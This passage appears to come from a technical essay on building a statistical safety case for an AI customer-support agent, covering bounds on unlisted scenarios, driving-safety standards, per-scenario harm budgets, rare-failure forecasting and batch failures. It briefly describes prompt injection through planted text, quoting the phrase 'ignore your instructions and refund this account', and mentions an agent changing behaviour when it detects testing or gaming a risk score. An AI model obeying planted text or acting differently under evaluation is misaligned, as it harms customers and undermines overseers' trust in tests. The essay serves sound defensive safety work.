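| 5 | 10.5 in 100,000 | 1 in 105 |

A developer who finds two unlisted sessions should add a row to the list for each. Sorting the same 100,000 sessions again would then find none outside the longer list, but that doesn't justify claiming the top-row bound for zero sightings, because any list passes this test if its author adds a row for every exception. The bound for two sightings, 6.3 in 100,000, still holds for the longer list, because any use outside the longer list was also outside the original. To claim a lower bound, the developer needs another fresh sample.

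The developer also has to choose the sample size in advance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the equivalent rule for road tests of driver-assistance systems. If the test allows no hazardous events and one occurs, the car has failed. The engineers may have to modify the system and start a new test, but they can't extend the old one, because extra chances make an unsafe system more likely to pass.

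### Sorters who miss things

The bound assumes that sorters recognise every unlisted session. If they recognise only a fraction *d* of them, the chance of a clean sample rises to (1 − *dw*)ⁿ and the bound becomes 3/(*dn*). If sorters miss half of the unlisted sessions, the bound doubles from 3 to 6 in 100,000.

The developer can estimate *d* by mixing made-up unlisted sessions into the sample and counting how many the sorters catch. If they catch 100 out of 200, the estimate is one half, but it is uncertain, so the case needs a bound on it too. Betschinske and colleagues give a rule for combining two such estimates, in which the chance that the combined result is wrong is at most the sum of the chances that each estimate is wrong. To keep 95% confidence overall, the developer can allow each estimate a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The bound on the remainder is then about 8.6 in 100,000, nearly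 three times the figure for perfect sorters.

Even that may be optimistic, since whoever writes the test sessions will write ones that look unusual. The sessions most worth catching look ordinary, like a routine account question with instructions hidden in an attachment. Adding a second sorter reduces careless mistakes but doesn't help when neither sorter can see the hidden text.

These problems get worse as the number of sessions grows. At a minute per session, one person would need about one working year to sort 100,000 sessions and about 30 to sort three million. The developer would probably use another AI model for most of the sorting. That solves the time problem, but *d* then depends on what that model misses, and it may miss the same things as the support agent.

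### Customers who come back

The derivation also assumes independent sessions, but one customer's sessions are often alike. Suppose the sample consists of 100,000 sessions, five from each of 20,000 customers. In the extreme case where all of a customer's sessions are of the same kind, the developer effectively has only 20,000 observations, and the bound rises from 3 in 100,000 to 15 in 100,000.

Survey statisticians roughly correct for cases in between by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of sessions per customer and *r* is the correlation between sessions from the same customer, from 0 to 1. With five sessions per customer and a correlation of 0.5, the 100,000 sessions give about as much information as 33,000 independent ones, and the bound is 9 in 100,000.

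How much this matters depends on what the developer is claiming. If it draws sessions at random from a year's records, the plain bound holds for that year's records, however often the same customers appear in them. Repeat customers become a problem when the claim is about people who have not called yet. (The bound says nothing, either, about whether use will change after the sampling period, which needs a separate test.)

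### Estimating the chance of something new

Counting the sessions that fall outside a frozen list is wasteful while the developer is still finding new kinds of session every week. At that stage, the developer can instead use those discoveries to estimate how much real use the list misses.

Suppose the sorters label every session with a specific type, such as "closing a dead relative's account", and create a new type whenever none fits. After 100,000 sessions they have 300 types, 12 of which have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next session will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen once by the number of sessions. Here that is 12 in 100,000, or 0.012%.

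The types already seen can indicate how much is unseen. If any one session is removed from the sample, its type still appears among the other 99,999 unless it is one of the 12 sessions whose type occurred only once. So 12 in 100,000 sessions had a type that none of the others had, and the next session should have about the same chance of being a new type.

Alan Turing devised the method during the Second World War. McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that the German navy took part of its Enigma key from a book of three-letter sequences in random order. People opening the book tended to pick entries that someone had used before, for instance at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current entry was one he had already seen. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953. According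 to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Good had by then forgotten Turing's simple justification and had to supply another.

If the developer assigns every type found so far to a row of the list, an unlisted session must be of a new type. The chance that a session is of a new type is then at least as large as the remainder's share. It may be much larger, because a new type can still fit an existing row, as a new type of refund request would fit a row for refund requests.

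The estimate depends on how finely the sorters distinguish types. If they treated every session as unique, all 100,000 types would have appeared once and the estimate would be 100%. If they recognised only "refund" and "not a refund", it would be zero. The labels should have roughly enough detail to capture differences that could affect whether the agent does harm, and no more. Choosing that level of detail takes judgement, and the developer should do it before seeing the estimate.

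### How far to trust the estimate

McAllester and Schapire show that the estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/*n*. An error in that direction is safe, and for 100,000 sessions it is at most one in 100,000. The larger worry is chance variation in a single sample. Chang and colleagues say that no exact confidence limits are known, but they compare several approximate ones. The simplest is

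*f*₁/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)/*n*

where *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. If five of the support agent's types have appeared twice, the limits are about 3 and 21 in 100,000. A second formula, which treats the number of one-off types as a Poisson count, gives 6 and 21. Chang and colleagues found in simulations that switching to the second formula when the square root is below 2 worked very well. Here it is 4.7, so the first applies, but the upper limits agree anyway. At 21 in 100,000, the chance of a new type could be 210 times the tolerance.

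When no type has appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is zero. If no type has appeared exactly twice either, the first formula also gives limits of zero, which are not credible. The second formula still gives a positive upper limit. If the full 5% error allowance is assigned to that limit, it is 3/*n*, the same as for a clean sample.

Limits that hold for every possible distribution of types are much wider. McAllester and Schapire's guaranteed upper bound adds 4.56 × √(ln(3/δ)/*n*) to the estimate, where δ is the permitted chance of error. For the support agent this comes to 2.9%, about 240 times the estimate. The developer would need about 85 trillion sessions to bring the added term down to one in a million. A newer guaranteed bound, which Chang and colleagues also test, gives about 0.4% for a sample with 300 types. So the useful limits are the approximate ones, which rest on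 assumptions about how common the rare types are. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that without such assumptions, the ratio of the estimate to the true value may not approach 1 even as the sample keeps growing.

Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, searched for better alternatives to Good–Turing using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate formulas and keeps the best. The estimators they found had a mean squared error about 80% as large as Good–Turing's, which means a typical error about 10% smaller. This is a real statistical improvement, but it is too small to help a developer who is off by a factor of 100.

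All of these limits apply to the total share of use made up of unseen situations. A developer may instead want to know how common any single unseen situation could be. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) treats this as a separate problem, because a limit on the total does not directly give a limit for each situation.

### Software testing as species discovery

Software testers face a similar problem when they have run a program on millions of inputs without a crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows the methods ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to find. It treats each input as an individual animal, whose species might be the path the input takes through the program's code.

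His worked example is a week-long run of AFL, a fuzzer (a tool that generates huge numbers of semi-random inputs), on a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it had tried 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate was below one in a million. The time since the last new path was nearly useless as an alternative measure, because it could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

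Böhme also uses a formula from ecology to estimate the number of unseen species, roughly *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ is the number of species seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice. After 12 hours, AFL had found an estimated 78% of the paths it could reach, and after 24 hours, 98%. For the support agent, with 12 types seen once and five seen twice, the formula gives about 14 unseen types, so a developer who had planned to stop looking should probably continue.

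Böhme then connects new paths to errors. If testers define an input's species by both its path and whether it crashes the program, and nothing has crashed yet, then every crashing species is still undiscovered. The chance that the next input causes a crash therefore cannot exceed the chance that it belongs to an undiscovered species. The same reasoning applies to the support agent if sorters label each session with its type and whether severe harm occurred. With no harm so far, the estimate of 12 in 100,000 is also an estimated upper bound on the chance of harm in the next session, but a poor one, because it is 120 times the tolerance.

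He notes that the estimates cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate and errors the crash detector can recognise. They also assume that the chance of drawing each species stays roughly constant, whereas AFL adjusts its search based on earlier results. In one run, AFL had exercised 70.5% of program statements after ten minutes and 83.3% after fifteen, when the extrapolation had predicted 71.7%. Across six programs and a total of eight months of fuzzing, he still found the estimates reasonably accurate, and they improved as the runs went on.

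A red team (people paid to attack a system) also adjusts its search as it learns. A Good–Turing estimate made from the team's attempts, like the success rate of the testers' attacks, would describe the team, not customers or thieves. Estimating *w*₀ requires counts from real sessions.

### Why a uniform prior gives the wrong kind of answer

A developer might prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with a prior, the beliefs held before seeing the data. The usual way to express ignorance is a uniform prior, which treats every possible split of sessions among *K* categories as equally likely. After *n* sessions, the expected share of a category that has appeared *a* times is (*a* + 1)/(*n* + *K*).

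Unfortunately, the estimate depends on how many categories someone drew. With six listed scenarios and one remainder, *K* is 7. Suppose someone splits the remainder into ten categories, such as job applications and messages meant for another company, and all ten are empty too. Each gets its own "+ 1", so the estimate for the whole remainder rises almost tenfold.

| Method | Before any data | After 1,000 sessions, none unlisted | After 100,000 sessions, none unlisted |
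|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, remainder undivided | 14% | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Uniform prior, remainder in ten parts | 63% | 1% | 10 in 100,000 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model (*s* = 2), either way | 0 to 100% | 0 to 0.2% | 0 to 2 in 100,000 |

Fox and Clemen found the same dependence in human judgements of probability. Here the dependence comes from the formula. More data do not remove it, because the ratio between the two uniform-prior estimates stays close to ten.

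The statistician Peter Walley held that such a difference should not arise. *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) states his embedding principle: uncertainty about a claim should stay the same when someone splits or merges the categories, provided the claim has not changed. "The next session will be unlisted" is the same claim whether the remainder is divided into ten categories or left as one.

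Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model satisfies this by using a set of priors instead of one. The set contains every way of spreading a fixed amount of prior belief, *s*, over the categories. This amount acts like a number of imaginary extra sessions, usually 1 or 2. The estimated probability of a category then ranges from *a*/(*n* + *s*), if none of the imaginary sessions falls in it, to (*a* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*), if all of them do. The range does not depend on *K*. Before any data it is 0 to 100%, which describes ignorance better than 14% does.

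The upper end of the range is the highest *expected* share, so the developer should not present 2 in 100,000 as an improvement on the bound of 3 in 100,000. The model can also produce a 95% limit. With *s* = 1 this limit is also 3 in 100,000, which is reassuring because the two approaches are quite different. With *s* = 2 it is 4.7 in 100,000, so the limit still depends on which *s* someone chooses.

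The model also has a weakness here, because it assumes that sorters see each session's true category. If a sorter might miss an unlisted session, then 100,000 sessions sorted as listed could all be unlisted ones that the sorter missed. This is extremely unlikely but possible, and for any amount of data, the set of priors includes some that put enough weight on the remainder to outweigh it. The range therefore stays at 0 to 100% however many sessions are sorted. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) studies this kind of case, where nobody observes the category directly. For the support agent, the clean-sample bound with a measured detection rate is more practical because it can allow for imperfect sorters.

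### How automated driving treats unknown scenarios

Car makers have dealt with unlisted situations for longer than AI developers have. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), the standard requires developers to evaluate known hazardous scenarios explicitly and to show by statistical testing that the "residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence". Suggested methods include randomly varying the details of scenarios. Manufacturers must also set up monitoring before release to catch whatever the tests missed.

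Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking, where the danger is that the car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind. If *A* is the highest acceptable rate of such events per kilometre, then to pass at 95% confidence the car must drive −ln(0.05)/*A*, or about 3/*A*, kilometres without one. This is the clean-sample bound solved for the length of the test.

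However, the road test counts the hazardous behaviour itself, in whatever situation it occurs, so it covers listed and unlisted scenarios together. The support agent's developer could do the same. Three million representative sessions without severe harm would bound the agent's overall harm rate at one in a million without a list, and it takes the same number to bound the share of sessions that fall outside the list at one in a million. The list is worth the trouble only if it allows a smaller sample, which requires the separate argument about how often unlisted sessions do harm. One clear advantage of counting situations is that the developer can begin with records of customers talking to human staff, before the agent has access to any money.

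Car makers also use a separate argument of this kind. Not every needless braking causes a crash, because there may be no car behind or its driver may react in time. Engineers can therefore divide the acceptable crash rate by the probability that a needless braking causes a crash, and test against the resulting higher rate of needless braking. For the support agent, dividing one in a million by one in 30 gives 3 in 100,000, the bound from the clean sample. Betschinske and colleagues warn that the probability of harm may depend on the system, so a figure from an older car may not fit a new one. They reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing and concluded that none could fully replace it. They also note that deriving the test distance in the same way for higher levels of automation gives an infeasible target.

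In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) propose a safety case template for the part of a self-driving car that detects objects. The template adds up the risk from a list of hazardous patterns, plus a residual for crashes that fit none of them. As a shortcut to bounding the residual, they suggest starting from a classification of pre-crash situations by NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The scenarios in that classification account for 99.4% of all reported crashes of light vehicles, so the other 0.6% could serve as a basis for the residual.

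This figure is useful because it is a share of crashes, not of driving. A situation that makes up a millionth of all driving but a tenth of all crashes would count as a tenth. The developer can convert the share into a rate by multiplying it by the overall crash rate. If human drivers had one reported crash per 500,000 miles (an invented figure), crashes outside the classification would occur about once every 83 million miles.

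Salay and colleagues explicitly assume that data on crashes caused by humans apply to crashes caused by automated cars, and that only reported light-vehicle crashes matter. The first assumption is the weaker one because an object detector might mistake a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van for a real cyclist, which a human driver is unlikely to do. Crashes of that sort would be rare or absent in the human data, no matter how many years it covered.

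For the support agent, this kind of estimate could be badly wrong. Suppose the company has records of 500 past frauds against its human staff, and 497 of them, again 99.4%, fit the list. A human clerk who opens an invoice containing the words "ignore your instructions and refund this account" doesn't obey them, so the 500 frauds would include no cases of planted text, the scenario that most worried the developer from the start. The records also leave out any fraud that the company never noticed.

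### A small share is not a small risk

All the methods that count sessions or types measure how often unlisted scenarios occur. The safety case is about how often harm occurs, and the two rates can be completely unrelated. The same distinction applies to the diagram in ISO 21448, which shows known and unknown scenarios as areas. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios, not the risk they pose.

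Suppose again that the remainder is one session in 100,000 and that one in ten of those sessions ends in severe harm. That is one harm per million sessions overall, which uses up the whole tolerance. If account questions make up 90% of sessions and one in ten million of them ends in severe harm, they produce only about 0.09 harms per million sessions. The remainder is then 90,000 times rarer than account questions but causes about 11 times as much harm.

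There are good reasons to expect something like this. The developer has tested the agent on the listed scenarios and built safeguards for them, so the remainder consists of situations that have had neither. A thief who has learned what the company checks for will also go outside the list on purpose, whereas honest customers end up there by accident. And the sessions that sorters miss are more likely to be ones that somebody disguised.

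The safety case therefore depends on an argument that at most one unlisted session in 30 does harm, and a larger sample of ordinary sessions can't supply it. A safeguard that works the same way whatever the session is about, like the daily cap on payments, might. Suppose a member of staff has to approve every large payment and every bulk release of records. The developer slips 90 fraudulent requests into the approval queue, and staff reject them all. By the same calculation as before, the 95% upper bound on the share they let through is about 3 in 90, or one in 30. This appears to meet the requirement, although two 95% bounds together guarantee only 90% confidence. But the developer had to invent those 90 requests, so they test only whether staff catch the kinds of fraud that somebody at the company had thought of.

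## Estimating harm in each scenario and adding up the total

The support agent's developer can learn how often each scenario occurs by counting sessions. To calculate the total, the developer also needs an upper bound on the harm rate in each scenario. The evidence for that bound can be tests, real sessions or a limit on what the agent can do, and it can differ from one scenario to the next.

### What the list saves

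Without a list, the company needs three million clean sessions, or three years of traffic, to support its tolerance. Only about 300 of those sessions would contain planted text. With a list, the developer can write 300 messages containing planted text instead of waiting for them. If all 300 tests are clean, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate for such messages is 1 in 100, which would use up the entire tolerance.

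If a scenario may use the whole tolerance, the number of clean tests it needs is

clean tests ≈ 3 × share ÷ tolerance

This comes to 300 for planted text, about 300,000 for refunds and 2.7 million for account questions. The total is three million, the same number the company would have needed without a list. So a developer who tests every scenario this way spends less time waiting for rare cases but still needs as much evidence. The large reduction in evidence comes from finding a reason not to test the common scenarios at all.

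Makers of self-driving cars have had the same argument about whether to test by scenario or by distance. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, show that neither is always better at finding faults. They consider a single fault confined to one scenario. Dividing a fixed number of tests equally among the scenarios works better than sampling real use at random if the faulty scenario is rarer in real use than in the tests, and worse if it is more common.

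Suppose the support agent's developer has 3,000 tests and gives 1,000 to each of the three original scenarios. If the fault affects one planted message in 200, the developer has a 99% chance of finding it, compared with about 0.15% if the 3,000 tests were random sessions. If the fault instead affects one account question in 1,000, the chance is 63%, compared with 93% for random sessions.

Finding more faults does not necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing dozens of these could leave the harm rate almost unchanged.

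### The completed case

To calculate the total, the developer merges the six listed scenarios back into three rows. It combines the two kinds of refund, and groups staff trials and requests about someone else's account with account questions, assuming the company gives the agent the same read-only access in all of them. The developer then divides the tolerance of one in a million, or 10 in 10 million, among the rows.

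| Row | Share of sessions | Allowance, per 10 million sessions | Highest harm rate that fits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account questions | 90% | 0 | – | Read-only access and a limit on records excludes the harm |
| Refunds | 9.99% | 4 | 1 in 250,000 | About 750,000 clean sessions |
| Planted text | 0.01% | 3 | 3 in 1,000 | About 1,000 clean tests |
| Remainder | at most 3 in 100,000 | 3 | 1 in 100 | An argument, with no data behind it |
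| Total | | 10 | | |

The zero for account questions depends on the permissions working as the developer expects. If the agent decides when a conversation has become a refund request, and can then open the payment tool, a confused or manipulated agent can lift its own restriction, so some other part of the system has to make that decision.

Refunds would take the longest to test. The company handles about 100,000 of them a year, so 750,000 clean sessions would take seven and a half years. The developer could replay old refund requests against a copy of the payment system, if the company has kept enough of them. It could also raise the allowance for refunds from 4 to 6 and cut the allowance for planted text from 3 to 1, which would save 250,000 refund sessions and require only 2,000 more planted-text tests.

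Splitting the row into ordinary and redirected refunds would save far more tests. Suppose the payment system sends every ordinary refund to the original card, never refunds more than that card paid, and holds large refunds for staff to review. If these controls rule out the severe harm from ordinary refunds, only redirected refunds need testing. They make up one session in 1,000, so an allowance of 4 in 10 million permits a harm rate of 4 in 10,000 among them, and about 7,500 clean tests would be enough.

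The 1,000 planted-text tests are feasible, but they support the claim only if real thieves are no better than the testers at planting text that works, and the agent does not change its behavior when it can tell it is being tested. If thieves succeed three times as often as testers, the developer needs about 3,000 tests in which no attack succeeds.

A clean sample of 100,000 sessions bounds the remainder's share, but the developer still has to argue that at most one unlisted session in 100 ends in severe harm. To support that figure, the test of the approval queue would need 300 rejected frauds instead of 90, and it would still cover only frauds that somebody had imagined. If the true rate were one in ten, the remainder could contribute three severe harms per million sessions, three times the tolerance, and the other rows would not reveal it.

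### Confidence in the total

The table relies on three samples: the refund sessions, the planted-text tests, and the 100,000 sessions used to bound the remainder's share. The chances that each of the three bounds is wrong add up to as much as 15%, so the developer can be only 85% confident that all three hold.

To get back to 95%, the developer can allow each bound a one-in-60 chance of error. The 3 in the formula for clean tests then becomes −ln(1/60), or about 4.1. Every sample has to be about 37% larger, which means roughly 1.02 million refund sessions, 1,370 planted-text tests and 137,000 sorted sessions.

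This way of combining the bounds is safe, but it is more conservative than necessary if the developer only needs the total and no sample contained severe harm. Suppose the true total were one in a million and all the harm came from refunds. One refund session in 100,000 would then end in severe harm, and the chance of seeing none in 750,000 sessions would be about 1 in 1,800. If some of the harm came from the other two rows, three samples without severe harm would be even less likely. A developer who promised beforehand to withdraw the case after any failure could therefore claim far more than 95% confidence in the total, provided the samples are independent and the argument about unlisted sessions is right.

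The developer could also use this to collect less data. Testing each row as if it could use the whole tolerance would be enough for 95% confidence in the total, and would take 300,000 refund sessions, 300 planted-text tests and 30,000 sorted sessions. The same reasoning removes the penalty for splitting a scenario into many parts, as long as every part is clean. But the bound on each individual row becomes weaker, so the developer has weaker evidence to rely on when the mix of sessions changes.

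### When a share is wrong

Testing can bound a scenario's harm rate, but the bound is useful only if the scenario's share of sessions is also right. Suppose planted text makes up one session in 1,000, ten times the recorded figure. The bound of 3 in 1,000 on its harm rate still holds, but the row can now contribute up to 3 harms per million sessions, and the upper bound on the total rises to 3.7 per million. The safety case then fails, even though the agent has not changed and every test result is still valid. The developer would need 10,000 clean tests instead of 1,000 to bring planted text back within its allowance.

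An error of that size is quite possible. Sorters may recognise only one in ten sessions with planted text, or a trick that works may spread among thieves within days. Even perfect sorters would leave some uncertainty, because 100,000 sessions should contain only about ten with planted text. If the sorters find exactly ten, the 95% upper bound on the share is 17 in 100,000. Using that bound raises the number of clean tests needed from 1,000 to 1,700 and gives the developer a fourth bound to combine with the others. The refund share is much less uncertain because the sample contains 10,000 refunds.

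### Failures too rare to observe

Passing a test shows that the agent did not fail that time, but not how likely it was to fail. AI models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, the answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

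The probability of a harmful answer can therefore be informative even when no harmful answer has appeared. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this probability, *p*, for every query in an evaluation set and converts it into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. The paper assumes that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. It fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to much rarer queries.

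Suppose the support agent's developer does this with 1,000 refund requests, and the fitted line passes through the first two rows of this invented table.

| One refund request in … | has at least this chance of ending in severe harm | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Tests |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Tests |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Extrapolation |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Extrapolation |
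| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | Extrapolation |

Between the first two rows, the number of zeros falls from six to four, a factor of two thirds. The straight line continues to fall by the same factor, from 4 to 2.67, then 1.78, then 1.19. Averaging over all requests gives a harm rate of about 1.3 in a million, which is below the limit of 4 in a million in the completed case. The developer produced this estimate with 1,000 requests instead of 750,000.

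About nine tenths of that average comes from requests rarer than one in 1,000, where the developer has no observations and relies on an extrapolated line.

 

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested how far off such a line can be. They had a model generate 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and compared forecasts from small subsets with results from the rest. When they used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer, they were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20, while the developer's margin is a factor of three. Their forecasts of the riskiest query were also too low 34% of the time, whereas a 95% upper bound may be too low at most 5% of the time. The method still did better than fitting a standard bell curve to all the scores, which gave forecasts that were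 too low 72% of the time.

A later test, in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), was less favourable. It used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. The paper explains that the method needs the line to stay straight out to the rarest cases, and needs the evaluation set to include the kinds of input that are most dangerous in deployment. The forecast is too low if the true curve bends towards higher risk and too high if it bends the other way.

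A safety case has a more serious problem when the evaluation is missing a kind of input. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts were attacks that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A set of 44 evaluation prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the line described only the milder prompts. They also prove that if the distributions of evaluation and deployment inputs differ even very slightly, the gap between their worst cases can become arbitrarily large as deployment grows. In the refund example, 1,000 past requests from honest customers would give a neat line but no information about thieves.

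Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its risk scores follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

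The developer also needs a way to measure probabilities as small as one in a million for a single request. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times as likely as it would be from the original model, the original's rate of harmful answers is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. They could estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples. However, the method requires access to the model's weights, which a company that rents its model may not have, and the experiments covered single answers, not long conversations with tools.

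They also found that harmless rewording could greatly change the rate. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% when another model paraphrased it. A developer who tests one wording of each refund request could miss nearly all the risk. Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst case on unseen queries, but those queries and the ones used to make the prediction were all paraphrases of the same 309 requests, so this was a fairly easy test of how well the method handles new kinds of requests.

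Estimators of rare events can also fail by returning zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling beat extrapolation on small models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that when a search for rare inputs finds none, its estimate is zero. Their alternative splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. This method was usually more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, and a safety case should usually prefer overestimates. The zero for account questions rests on a control, so an estimated zero for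 refunds should not appear beside it in the table.

### Failures that strike many sessions at once

The total in the table is an average per session, so it can be the same whether harms happen one at a time or together. All the company's sessions use the same model, fraud filter and payment system. If the fraud filter fails for an afternoon, or a thief publishes a message that works, many sessions become dangerous at once.

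Suppose the company handles a million sessions a year, with an average of one severe harm per million sessions. The table below compares harms that occur one at a time with harms that occur in batches, where the batches occur independently of each other.

| Harms per batch | Chance of any severe harm in a year | Chance of at least 10 | Chance of at least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | about 1 in 9 million | practically zero |
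| 10 | 9.5% | 9.5% | practically zero |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The expected number of harms is one a year in every row. With batches of 100, the company will probably see no harm for decades and then suffer a hundred harms at once. A company that could absorb ten thefts but not a hundred should much prefer harms that occur singly, even though it would then be far more likely to suffer some harm in any given year.

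An error in the permissions behind the account-questions row could produce such a batch. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone misconfigures the read-only access, and that one account question in 10,000 would then end in severe harm. Averaged over years, this adds 0.09 harms per million sessions, less than a tenth of the tolerance, but in a year when the misconfiguration happens, the company should expect about 90 severe harms.

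Clean sessions are weak evidence against such events. A year without a misconfiguration may include a million clean sessions, but together they count as only one observation of whether a misconfiguration happens in a year. The company would need about 300 years without one to show that the yearly chance is below 1%. Zhao and colleagues make a related point about driving statistics, which are often calculated by assuming independent events and a constant failure rate. Software updates and changing surroundings can violate both assumptions, though Zhao and colleagues still consider them a useful approximation in practice. The assumptions are reasonable for ordinary variation between customers, but not for a fault in something that every session shares. Jones and colleagues also treat answers as independent when they multiply the queries' probabilities to calculate the chance of at least one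 harmful answer.

The developer can instead cause the shared failure in a test system, by switching off the fraud filter or loosening a permission, and measure the harm rate while the failure lasts. A daily cap on payments limits the size of a batch, and an alarm that stops the agent after the first few losses limits it further. The safety case should also state a separate limit for large batches, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of ten or more severe harms, because a system can meet the tolerance per session and still exceed that limit.

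### How driving engineers add up risk

In driving, each term in the sum usually has three factors. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) multiplies how often a scenario occurs by the probability of a crash in it and by how serious the crash would be, then adds the results over all scenarios. The frequencies come from data from vehicles on the road, and the crash probabilities and injury estimates come from simulations.

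Including severity can change which scenario matters most. In the completed case, refunds may cause 4 severe harms in 10 million sessions and planted text may cause 3. If a refund theft costs $20,000 on average and a planted-text attack costs $500,000, the expected losses are 0.8 cents and 15 cents per session, so planted text is about 19 times as costly. Like the expected number of harms, expected loss is an average and doesn't show whether harms come in batches. The driving sum also leaves out any remainder beyond the conditions the car is designed for.

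In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) combine evidence in a way that shows which situations are untested. They divide the conditions a car may meet into situations, such as a windy night with rain, and keep a separate record of successes and failures for each. From each record they calculate a degree of belief that the component is safe in that situation, and a degree of uncertainty that shrinks as evidence accumulates. They then weight each situation by how often it occurs. In a test on pedestrian-detection software, this method revealed weaknesses in particular situations and gaps in the data that a single pooled failure rate had hidden.

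For the support agent, 1,000 clean planted-text tests would leave an uncertainty of 2 ÷ 1,002, or about 0.2%. The remainder has no tests, so its uncertainty would be 100%. If the developer splits uncertainty evenly between safe and unsafe, the remainder's expected harm rate is 50%, and its contribution is 15 times the tolerance. A pooled rate from 751,000 clean tests would look excellent without revealing that the remainder was untested. But the even split is arbitrary, and the result is an expected value, so it cannot replace a 95% upper bound.

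The method also calculates how common a combination of conditions is by multiplying the frequencies of the individual conditions, which is correct only if the conditions are independent. Suppose 10% of support messages have attachments and 1% come from new accounts. Multiplying gives 0.1% for messages with both. If nearly all new accounts belong to thieves who send attachments, the true figure is close to 1%, about ten times the estimate.

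Engineers also disagree about when to stop testing. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for testing driving software in simulation, stops when recent runs have added little coverage and few new kinds of failure, and the uncertainty interval around the failure rate is narrow enough. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) stops only when two indicators both pass their thresholds. In a test where another car cuts in ahead, one indicator passed several times too early, but the other kept the search going until 2,750 samples.

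These rules are a sensible way to decide when further searching has become unproductive, but they show that the risk is acceptable only if the developer ties the thresholds to the allowances. If the support agent's developer accepted an interval 1% wide for planted text, the developer could stop testing after 300 clean tests, with an upper bound more than three times what the allowance permits. Zhao and colleagues argue that the stopping rule should depend on how much remaining risk the assessors will accept, and that covering every category of scenario does not measure that risk. Betschinske and colleagues note that the standard's rule for clean kilometres is valid only if the routes cover both known and unknown hazards well enough, so a million kilometres on one quiet motorway would be weak evidence.

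Simulated tests also need to be checked against real ones. In an illustration by Zhao and colleagues, near misses occur in 17 of 500 real drives (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require at least 95% confidence that the two estimates are within two percentage points of each other, but get only 83%, so the simulator fails. The check works because near misses are fairly common. For failures as rare as the support agent's severe harm, a small real sample and a simulated one would probably both contain none, so the two would agree even if the simulator were badly wrong.

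## Testing the list against successive deployments

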